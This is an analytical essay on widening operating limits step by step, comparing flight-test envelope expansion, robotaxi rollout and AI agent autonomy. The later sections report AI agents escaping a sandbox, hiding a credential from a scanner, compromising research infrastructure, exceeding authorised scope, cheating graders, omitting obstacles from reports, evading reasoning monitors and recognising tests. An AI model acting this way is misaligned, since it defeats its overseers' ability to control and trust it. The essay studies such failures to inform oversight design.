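How much a step completed without problems reveals about the next one depends on the order of the steps, whether warning signs appear before failures, whether results match predictions, and whether the system stays the same between steps. Keeping exposure small and being able to return to earlier limits add nothing to that evidence, but they limit the harm when the evidence is misleading.

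| Condition | Aircraft envelope expansion | Robotaxi expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in order | Mostly met: speed, load and altitude are numbers | Partly met: speed and rainfall are numbers, but cities and work zones are not |
| Precursor before failure | Often met for flutter and loads; not for sudden flutter or crew error | Weak: several candidates, little public evidence that they predict driverless crashes |
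| Prediction written down | Usually met, though teams can explain away a bad result | Met inside Waymo, which sets targets beforehand; outsiders cannot check |
| Same system, or retested | Mostly met: a changed aircraft repeats the affected tests | Partly met: software changes often, and much of the retesting is in simulation |
| Small exposure | Met: one aircraft, a few people, minutes at each point | Met with the first few cars; not once a whole fleet has the same software |
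| Working retreat | Usually met at height; poor near the ground or once flutter starts | Usually met for one car on a quiet street; poor on freeways or when many cars stop |

### Where aircraft testing falls short

Damping usually falls before flutter, but it can fall too late or too suddenly for the next test point to be safe. Watching the gap between the frequencies of two vibration modes as well helps only sometimes. On the X-56A, the frequencies moved closer together before damping began to drop, but on the small test wing that Lind studied, the frequencies did not seem to converge until the speed was very close to flutter. A team that had learned from the X-56A to trust the frequency gap would have had almost no warning on Lind's wing.

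A team can also measure the right quantity for the wrong vibration mode. As Lind's wing approached flutter, one mode became less stable while the other became more stable. To engineers with good data only on the improving mode, the aircraft would have appeared to be getting safer. That could easily have happened, because the shaker often failed to excite the bending mode, which was the one that fluttered.

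No sensor on the structure would have warned of the early unlocking of the feather that destroyed SpaceShipTwo. The Gulfstream G650 team wrote down a predicted stall angle before its tests, then used it to dismiss two real stalls. A written prediction protects a crew only if someone has the authority to declare it wrong and stop the tests.

### Which driving conditions lie on a scale

Some limits on a self-driving car are as easy to put in order as airspeeds. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets out such limits for a car that parks itself. It classes rain as light below 0.25 cm an hour, moderate up to 0.77 cm and heavy above that. It divides fog into five levels, from visibility of more than 1,610 metres down to less than 60 metres. An operator could work through these bands much as a test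 pilot works through speeds.

The bands interact, as speed and altitude do for an aircraft. When Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives to refine their limits, one rule allowed speeds up to about 44 km/h, but only for certain combinations of headlight brightness and sun angle. An operator that had cleared speed and lighting separately could not assume that it had cleared every combination of the two.

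Rainfall rate is also an imperfect guide to danger on the road, because the depth of standing water depends partly on drainage and on how long the rain has lasted. A car that has driven safely in rain of 0.5 cm an hour could still meet a flooded underpass at 0.3 cm an hour, late in a long storm.

Other conditions have no scale. In the same parking example, the road type is either an open or a closed car park, and neither is further out than the other. Houston and Phoenix can't be ranked the way 300 and 350 knots can. They differ in rainfall, road layout and driving habits, and a company has to test each difference that matters.

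Work zones are harder still. Suppose a closure can have any of ten features, such as darkness, workers on foot, a missing sign or a police car. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and staging each feature alone covers ten of them. Testers can create a partial order by adding one feature at a time to a layout that the car has already handled. But the sequence they choose may miss a failure that occurs only when two particular features are present together. Waymo's Bay Area failures of May 2026 may have been of this kind.

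### Do hard braking, calls for help and near misses predict crashes?

A useful precursor has to be more common than crashes and have similar causes. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested hard braking by human drivers as a precursor, comparing about ten years of crash records from California and Virginia with braking data that Google collected from cars using Android Auto. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches of road as reported crashes did, so it can reveal a dangerous place much sooner.

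Roads with more hard braking also had more crashes, after the researchers allowed for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. The strength of the link varied greatly. Their model relates the crash rate to the logarithm of the braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a road with twice as much hard braking has

2^0.23 ≈ 1.17

times the crash rate in Virginia, or 17 percent more. In California the increase is only about 1 percent. Both results are statistically significant, but the Californian one is too small to be much use as a warning.

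One freeway merge in California, for example, had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and drivers there braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state. Yet with a coefficient of 0.02, braking hard 70 times as often raises the expected crash rate by only about 9 percent, while the presence of a ramp multiplies it by about 3.5.

Another limitation is that Li and colleagues compared braking data from a recent month with crashes from earlier years, so they could show which roads are dangerous but not that braking rises before crashes do. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a narrower study of eight junctions with traffic lights, which found that hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line correlated strongly with rear-end crashes over 4.5 years. That makes sense, because both happen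 when a driver notices stopped traffic too late.

Robotaxis have failed in a different way. A car that does not recognise a coned-off lane will not brake for it, and the Waymo that carried an AJC videographer drove into flood water at about normal speed. The rate of hard braking would have stayed low in both cases. It could even rise as the software improved, if the cars became better at avoiding other people's mistakes.

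Requests for remote help look more promising. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes SAE's definition of remote assistance as information or advice for a driverless car "when the ADS [automated driving system] encounters a situation it cannot manage". The number of requests should therefore show how often cars reach the limits of what they can do.

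In the San Francisco power cut, the count of requests did give some warning. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that its cars met dark signals from about noon and had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Such an increase is a sensible trigger for stopping, but in this case it warned of blocked streets and left less than an hour to act.

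Requests for help are much weaker evidence about crashes, because a car sends one only when its software flags a situation as uncertain. The software may not have flagged anything in the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. A remote worker's answer can also introduce an error. The NTSB found that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

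All seven American companies questioned in the same investigation refused to say how often their cars need remote help. Even if they published a rate, a fall could mean that the cars had improved, or only that engineers had set them to request help less readily. Waymo's new software for power cuts should itself reduce the number of requests.

Before companies remove the specialist, they can also count disengagements, the moments when the human driver takes over or the system hands back control. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a finding that, in California's records for 2014 to 2017, one disengagement in 178 led to a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) summarises another analysis, which estimated that 68 percent of disengagements prevented an imminent collision. That estimate depends on a judgement about what would have happened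 otherwise. Companies lose this measure when the specialist leaves the car, which is when they most need a warning.

Simulated near misses remain available after that change, and engineers can produce them in large numbers, but their value depends on the simulator. Participants told Song and colleagues that a simulator good enough to test a car's planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception, and that computer-generated emergencies can be unrealistic. For example, if the simulated car always sees the cones at a closure, it will have no near misses there, even if a real car would drive into the closure.

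Waymo could test on its own data whether near misses predict injury crashes. At 4 million miles a week and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it has about 35 injury crashes a quarter. It could publish a forecast for the next quarter based on near misses, then compare it with the actual count. That would be a fair test for ordinary city driving. For freeway closures, Waymo would probably have too few crashes to learn anything, so it would have to rely more on staged tests.

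### One aircraft and thousands of cars

Engineers measured Lind's wing for about a minute and a half at each test point. When the shaker worked, that was long enough for a useful reading, because damping can be measured without causing a failure. A good precursor to failure, such as damping, therefore makes a small amount of testing informative. Without one, a robotaxi company has to drive until failures appear or until it has covered enough miles without them.

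Waymo's fleet had 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to the company's *Advice, Not Control* (2026), and at its usual weekly mileage it drove about 24,000 miles an hour. If Waymo installed a new software version on every car at once and took an hour to notice a fault, the fleet would drive about 24,000 miles with that version. If only 30 cars had it, they would drive about 240 miles. But those 30 cars would need a week to cover 40,000 miles, and even human drivers would probably have no injury crash over that distance.

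Waymo (2023) presented shared software as an advantage, comparing an update to a driving lesson for one car that "teaches the whole fleet". An update also spreads any undetected fault to the whole fleet. In an aircraft test, a new fault stays on one aircraft until the team has looked at the data, whereas seven Waymos drove into closed lanes on a single day.

Shared software also makes a clean record less informative than it looks. If a hundred cars pass the same closure, the hundredth pass adds little to the first. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials,

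n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of passes, m is the number at each closure, and ρ measures how alike the results at one closure are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose cars make 10,000 passes without a mistake, 100 at each of 100 closures, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number is then about 198. By the rule of three, the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to about 1.5 percent. The value of ρ here is a guess, but it should be well above zero for cars that run the same software. A hundred different closures would be better evidence than many more trips past the same one.

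Even a small software change can matter. One of Song's participants said that a driving model can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a car's computer. A team that tested the original would need to test the compressed version too.

The cars also share their fallbacks. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide in February, or one for every 43 cars. They answer requests from a common pool, usually within seconds each, according to a Waymo letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). This works well when requests are unrelated, but during the power cut they had a common cause. The outage also cut electricity to Waymo's own facilities, so the company began recalling cars to the depot at about 3 pm.

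Over 96 percent of the long stops that day ended with the car driving on by itself. But in many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews, police or fire crews had to contact remote staff or switch off the self-driving system by hand, so the retreat depended on people who had other emergencies to deal with.

Stopping can also lead to a crash. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a study of crash reports in which the most typical pattern was an automated car stopping suddenly and another vehicle hitting it. In Waymo's first million driverless miles, 55 percent of its crashes happened while its car was stationary. *Initial Indications of Safety* takes this to mean that the other driver was at fault. That may often be true, but the car could still have chosen a bad place to stop.

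### Who accepted the risk

A test crew knows that the flight is a test, agrees to fly and can refuse. Their agreement means less when they lack information about the risks. The four people aboard the G650 had accepted the risks of a take-off test, but their team did not know that the wing had already stalled twice.

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but nearby cyclists and road workers make no such choice. In January 2026, the CPUC asked companies about notice and consent for passengers. Waymo replied that companies should get each rider's consent before a trip that uses driver-assistance features with a human driver responsible. Neither the questions nor the reply covered people outside the car.

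Operators can fairly answer that nobody consents to sharing the road with drunk or distracted drivers either. If robotaxis injure fewer people, the cyclist is better off even without having consented. I find this persuasive for city streets, where Waymo has a long record. I find it much less persuasive for the first months of a new condition, because the benefit is still a prediction, and people who never agreed to the test bear some of the harm if it is wrong.

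No one can get consent from everyone on a public road, so a public body has to decide for them. Regulators therefore have a reason to see the prediction and the stopping rule before each large step, and to require a smaller first step than they would for volunteers.

### What success in many cities can show

The operators' strongest reply is that they do not depend on one step predicting the next. Waymo calls its system a "generalizable Driver" and argues that similar results in many cities show it has learned to drive as a person does, rather than memorising particular streets.

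The crash data support this more strongly than the headline figure suggests. Across the five cities Waymo analyses, its highest injury-crash rate was about 1.7 times its lowest, compared with about 3.4 times for the human benchmark. If the system worked only where engineers had tuned it to the streets, its results would probably vary more. Atlanta and Austin account for only about 18 injury crashes between them, so their rates are rough, but the pattern supports the claim for everyday driving.

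Five cities are still a small sample, however many miles were driven in them. If the system would fail in 45 percent of all cities, there would be about a 5 percent chance that five chosen at random would all go well. Engineers know far more than this calculation assumes, and the margins in the five cities were wide, so the real risk is probably much lower. But Waymo did not choose its cities at random. It started in Phoenix, which is dry and sunny, and success in any number of mild cities would not show that the system can handle winter.

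Rare situations remain the weak point. In 2022 Waymo gave handling construction zones as its example of a skill that carries over from place to place, and pointed to testing in 13 states. The failures of 2026 showed that faults can also carry over from one place to another.

The CPUC asked whether a company should have to attest again to its cars' experience when it changes its operating domain, for example by adding freeways. In January 2026 Waymo opposed this requirement for "expansions and other incremental modifications" by companies already in service. Waymo's position is reasonable for a few more streets beside an existing area. But adding freeways is a large step for the car, even though it adds only one item to a list of road types.

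A record of accurate forecasts would support the operators' case better than a good average. Waymo has described testing its system in a virtual replica of a new city to measure how it generalises. If it published its forecasts for the city, including how often specialists would take over and how the cars would handle school buses and lane closures, outsiders could compare them with the results. Accurate forecasts for ten different cities would be a reason to trust the forecast for an eleventh, at least for the situations they covered. A wrong forecast would show Waymo where to expand more slowly before there was a crash.

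## Widening the autonomy of AI agents in steps

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system. Its delegated autonomy is what it may do without a person approving each action. A company can widen that autonomy by relaxing any one of at least six limits while keeping the others fixed.

| Limit | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | Correct one function | Rebuild a whole program |
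| Permissions | Read files | Change files, spend money |
| Network reach | A sandbox, meaning a closed-off computing environment | The open internet |
| Reversibility | Drafts and saved copies | Sent emails, payments, deleted data |
| Number of copies | One agent | Hundreds at once |
| Human review | Before every action | Once a day, or only after an alarm |

Task length, the number of copies and the time between reviews are numbers, so a company can raise them gradually, as a test pilot adds 5 mph at a time. The other limits are permissions that an agent either has or lacks, more like the types of road a robotaxi may use. A company can still widen these in steps, by raising a cap on how much money the agent can send or by approving websites one at a time.

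The limits also multiply. The number of actions that agents take before anyone looks at them is

copies × actions per hour × hours between reviews

An agent that takes 60 actions an hour, with a review every ten minutes, takes 10 actions between reviews. Sixteen such agents, with one review at the end of an eight-hour day, take 7,680 actions before the review. A company that had tried sixteen agents under close review, and one agent with a daily review, would still have no experience of running sixteen agents with a daily review. Flight testers have the same problem if they increase speed and altitude only separately.

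### Published levels of autonomy

Several researchers have tried to classify the autonomy of AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) summarises some of their work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead describe an agent by four separate properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy.

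A ladder of autonomy levels is useful for describing a product but too coarse for planning the next step. A person watching an agent sort holiday photographs and a person watching one trade shares both count as observers, but the second agent can lose a lot of money in a minute.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes inspecting the code that runs an agent and scoring it for possible impact and built-in oversight. A reviewer could spot a missing approval step before the agent runs. But the reviewer can't tell from the code what the model will try to do with its permissions, so someone still has to run the agent.

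### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, that time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It did not jump with each new model, so the increase probably came from users' growing confidence or ambition as well as from better software.

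By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned these requests off completely in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The people with 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. The analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day by the time Anthropic published it in February.

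Watching an agent is enough when someone can undo its mistakes. A programmer who stops an agent halfway through a bad edit can restore the old version, but no one can take back a wrong email after the recipient has read it. Anthropic classed only 0.8 percent of actions by its customers' agents as irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would stop an agent about once every 125 actions, which most users could tolerate.

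These classifications are rough because Claude made them and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. A person seemed to be involved in 73 percent of actions, but Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because Claude sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved.

A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Flight testers do the opposite and watch most closely near the aircraft's limits. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes tedious when there are thousands of them. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which helps, but like a robotaxi calling for remote help, it asks only when it detects that it is unsure.

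The number of agents running at once inside AI laboratories has grown fast. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10 percent were running at least 16, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The agents' combined running time per researcher rose from 4 hours a day to about 46. Anthropic staff told outside reviewers that AI still mainly assists with research rather than contributing fully autonomously, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

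Anthropic's internal coding data come closest to measuring a step toward wider autonomy. From August to December 2025, the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Neither figure measures what happened when things went wrong.

### Time horizons as a scale

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known scale for task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt each task and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

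The curve has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's older task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points give a k of about 0.58, and the rest of this table follows from the curve.

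| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80 percent | 27 minutes |
| 95 percent | About 2 minutes |
| 99 percent | About 7 seconds |

Only the first two rows are METR's estimates. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The last two rows could therefore be badly wrong, but they show why a five-hour horizon does not mean a company can leave an agent alone with five-hour jobs.

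The horizon reflects how long tasks take people, not how long an agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a "five-hour" task in an hour.

METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that its current task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon as 4 hours.

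Another difficulty is that some agents cheat, passing a task by exploiting the way it is marked, so METR's reviewers look for suspicious runs and may rescore them. In 100 runs at one task length, an agent might have 45 honest successes, 15 cheats and 40 failures. Its success rate would be 60 percent if METR counted the cheats as successes, 45 percent if it counted them as failures, and 53 percent if it left them out. The horizon would therefore be above or below this length depending on the rule. The June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on which rule METR used. For someone deciding how much freedom to give an agent, a cheat is worse than a failure, because the agent has ignored what the person wanted and may report success.

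The figures are much lower in laboratory data on real work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the improvement may not be due entirely to better models.

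The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A company that allowed longer tasks because of the first figure could find that its agents often fail at the second kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found that time horizons in other fields, including self-driving, grew similarly but differed greatly in length.

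Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He compares these with benchmark horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may come from how he made the comparison. He extrapolated the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability, and METR times people who are new to the code, while a laboratory's own researchers know it well. Naam says this difference in familiarity alone could produce a gap of up to tenfold, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. He wants forecasters to rely on real-world data now that some exist. I think companies should do the same when widening an agent's limits, setting task length from their own agents' record on their own work and using METR's scale only as a hint that a new model may differ.

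A time horizon also doesn't measure what an agent costs to run. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, METR gave six models up to $10,000 a run and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. A laboratory could use such a figure to set an agent's budget, just as it uses task length to choose the agent's assignments.

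### A worked example with refunds

Suppose a shop's agent has issued 300 refunds of $50 each without an error. By the rule of three, its error rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If every error loses the full amount, the average loss is below $0.50 per refund.

The manager wants to raise the limit to $500. With the same 1 percent bound, the possible loss becomes $5 per refund. Bringing it back to $0.50 requires a bound of 0.1 percent, which takes 3,000 clean refunds. The table shows the intermediate steps for a shop that handles 100 refunds a day.

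| Refund limit | Clean refunds for a bound of $0.50 each | Days |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 300 | 3 |
| $100 | 600 | 6 |
| $200 | 1,200 | 12 |
| $500 | 3,000 | 30 |

The small refunds count towards the 3,000 only if large refunds resemble them. They may not, because a fraudster has more to gain from a false $500 claim and expensive goods often have different return rules. So the shop should keep a separate count for each size of refund, just as a robotaxi company should count freeway miles separately.

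A record also counts as clean only if somebody has checked it. If wrong refunds are discovered only when the accounts close at the end of the month, last week's apparently perfect record may include errors that nobody has found yet.

The shop can tighten another limit instead of waiting. If it holds each payment for a day and staff catch nine out of ten errors in that time, the loss falls by 90%, and 300 error-free refunds are again enough at $500. A $2,000 daily cap in the payment system limits the damage on any one day, however the agent behaves.

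Adding copies has the opposite effect. A hundred copies that each issue 10 refunds an hour issue 1,000 an hour in total. If a customer finds a false story that gets a refund from one copy, it will probably work on all of them. At $50 a refund, the shop could lose up to $50,000 while a manager is away for an hour's lunch.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company widened an AI model's operating limits, tightened them and then widened them again in the first half of 2026. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it also did things that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught.

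One case occurred in an internal evaluation using the same training contest as METR's cost study. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and got out. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

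OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

In another case, the model disguised an access credential to get it past an automated scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a control that judged each action separately was poorly suited to catching the sequence.

This model's persistence made it better at hard tasks but also more likely to exceed its limits. A team that tracked only its success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the violations.

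OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It had found that its models retained instructions less well in long sessions, and it trained the new model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that reads the whole course of a session, can pause it, and prompts the user to look. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention.

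This is close to what a flight-test team would do after a bad test point, but the evidence for continuing is weak. OpenAI gave no counts, and it tested the monitor on situations like those that had inspired it, so the result provides little evidence about new kinds of failure. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. The Gulfstream G650's early rolls also did no damage, and the engineers explained them away.

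OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The same day, it shut down a computing service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training later resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, stayed on hold for two weeks for the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI did not connect the two events in its post, and they may have involved different models. The safeguards it described covered staff using one model, and training runs need separate controls.

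### A shelved model and tests that reached real systems

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

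Jain also described a trade-off, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A model that stops at every obstacle is of little use, and GPT-6.1 had improved on what she called "laziness". The long-running model was also more persistent, but it went wrong by continuing where its predecessors had stopped.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". So one part of the reporting problem was worse than in the model already on sale, though it may be much milder than in GPT-6.1. Outsiders cannot tell why GPT-6.1 failed and GPT-6.2 Astra passed without the pass marks and both models' results.

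If a refund agent leaves its difficulties out of its reports, its record will look better than its actual performance, and the manager will use that record to decide how far to widen the agent's limits. The shop can guard against this by counting errors from bank statements and customer complaints, which the agent does not write.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. ITPro identified a testing firm, Irregular, as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. However the models behaved, the barrier around them was missing or incomplete, and a safety check on the models could not have fixed that.

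ITPro notes that OpenAI's incidents happened largely during internal evaluation, not customer use. Robotaxi companies let employees ride first to limit how many people a mistake can hurt. An internal stage gives much less protection with AI agents, because an agent that gets out of a laboratory's sandbox is on the same internet as everyone else.

### Applying the six conditions

The six conditions for trusting one step as evidence about the next apply unevenly to AI agents.

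| Condition | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Steps in order | Partly met: task length, copies and spending are numbers; permissions and kinds of work are not |
| Precursor before failure | Weak: attempts to get round a restriction give some warning, but newer models are harder to monitor |
| Prediction written down | Laboratories test before release, but publish few forecasts or pass marks |
| Same system, or retested | Weak: new models arrive within months, and late changes may miss outside tests |
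| Small exposure | Easy to arrange with one agent and a low cap; easy to lose by adding copies |
| Working retreat | Good for access, which a company can switch off; poor for actions already taken |

The most promising precursor is a blocked attempt, such as when an agent tries to make a forbidden connection and fails. The attempt does no harm but gives some evidence of what the agent will do with more freedom. A company can count blocked attempts per thousand actions at each setting and stop widening the limits if the rate rises. Like damping in flight tests, this rate can be measured without an accident. The measure fails when a model gets better at getting round the barrier, because successful escapes may never be counted.

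Monitors can also read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but this method seems to be getting less effective. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, even as OpenAI extended monitoring to all external use where the model has tools. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading this monitoring.

The finding for GPT-6 Astra comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide its reasoning, so it shows that Astra can do so, not that it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. A laboratory could reasonably conclude that the newer model is safer today and still worry, because the monitor may be less likely to catch a later model that behaves badly.

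### When a model recognises a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a wing flutters at the same speed whether or not anyone is measuring it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists it among the limits of its alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor.

If a model recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 10 percent carry any information about real use. In that case, 3,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results can bound its failure rate in real use. The share of tests a model recognises is hard to estimate, because it may recognise a test without writing that down.

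Thezvi thinks it is safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always be aware of being tested. The evidence does not go that far, because more signs of recognition in some tests do not establish that a model recognises every test, or that it behaves worse when it does not recognise one. But a company that is widening permissions cannot wait for this question to be settled, and it should give tests without failures less weight than the rule of three does.

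One way around the problem is to collect evidence from real work with low stakes, such as $50 refunds for real customers, where there is no test for the agent to detect. OpenAI's planned evaluations missed several habits of its long-running model, which the company then discovered through limited internal use. But a model that handles $50 honestly might act differently with $50,000, and a long series of small refunds could not reveal this.

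So some limits have to work however the model behaves, and written instructions can't guarantee that. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a group based at Princeton gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer questions from unpublished papers. The agents ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. A program that rejected overlong papers would have enforced the last rule. Similarly, a payment system can refuse any refund over $500, and a network can block every address that is not on a list.

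Such barriers can also fail. OpenAI's sandbox had held earlier models, partly because they gave up, but a more persistent one got out after about an hour. A barrier's record is therefore evidence only about the models that have tried to get past it. Before a company relies on an old sandbox for a new model, it should have that model try to get out, with a second barrier around the sandbox and nothing valuable between the two.

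### A new model is a new system

The objection about new models is in some ways harder to answer. When a shop replaces the model behind its refund agent, the 3,000 clean refunds are evidence about a system it no longer uses. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A shop that adopted both and handled 100 refunds a day would spend a large part of that time rebuilding its evidence.

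The intervals may shorten further. METR estimated, Infobae reports, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement.

Like a new model, a late change to the safeguards can make earlier test results out of date. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a general way to bypass OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration, as reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. A flight-test team would be in a similar position if it changed a control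 system and did not repeat the affected test points.

The shop can reuse its 3,000 old cases to test the new model, comparing the model's decisions with the correct ones and looking closely at every difference. That might take a day. The shop could then let the new model issue real refunds of up to $50, with the old $500 limit as a target and the old model ready to take over. The replay would catch many ordinary mistakes but reveal little about new tricks by customers or new behavior in the model, so the first real refunds should be small.

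Models can recognize when they are being tested, and companies replace them often. Both of these weaken the evidence from the previous step. The sensible response is to take a smaller next step, test again after each change, and set a cap that the model cannot raise. At present, a company often does not know why a model behaves as it does, but it can take these precautions anyway.

### What caution costs

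Tightly restricting AI agents means losing useful work. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents like the tools, but their answers suggest that a long pause would slow research considerably.

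Monitoring also has drawbacks. OpenAI says that checking all of GPT-6 Astra's outside work with tools takes significant computing power, and that the first safeguards for its long-running model interrupted people more than necessary. Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells these agents and so has an interest in avoiding such rules, but its point is fair, because a person who has to click "approve" hundreds of times a day will probably stop reading the requests.

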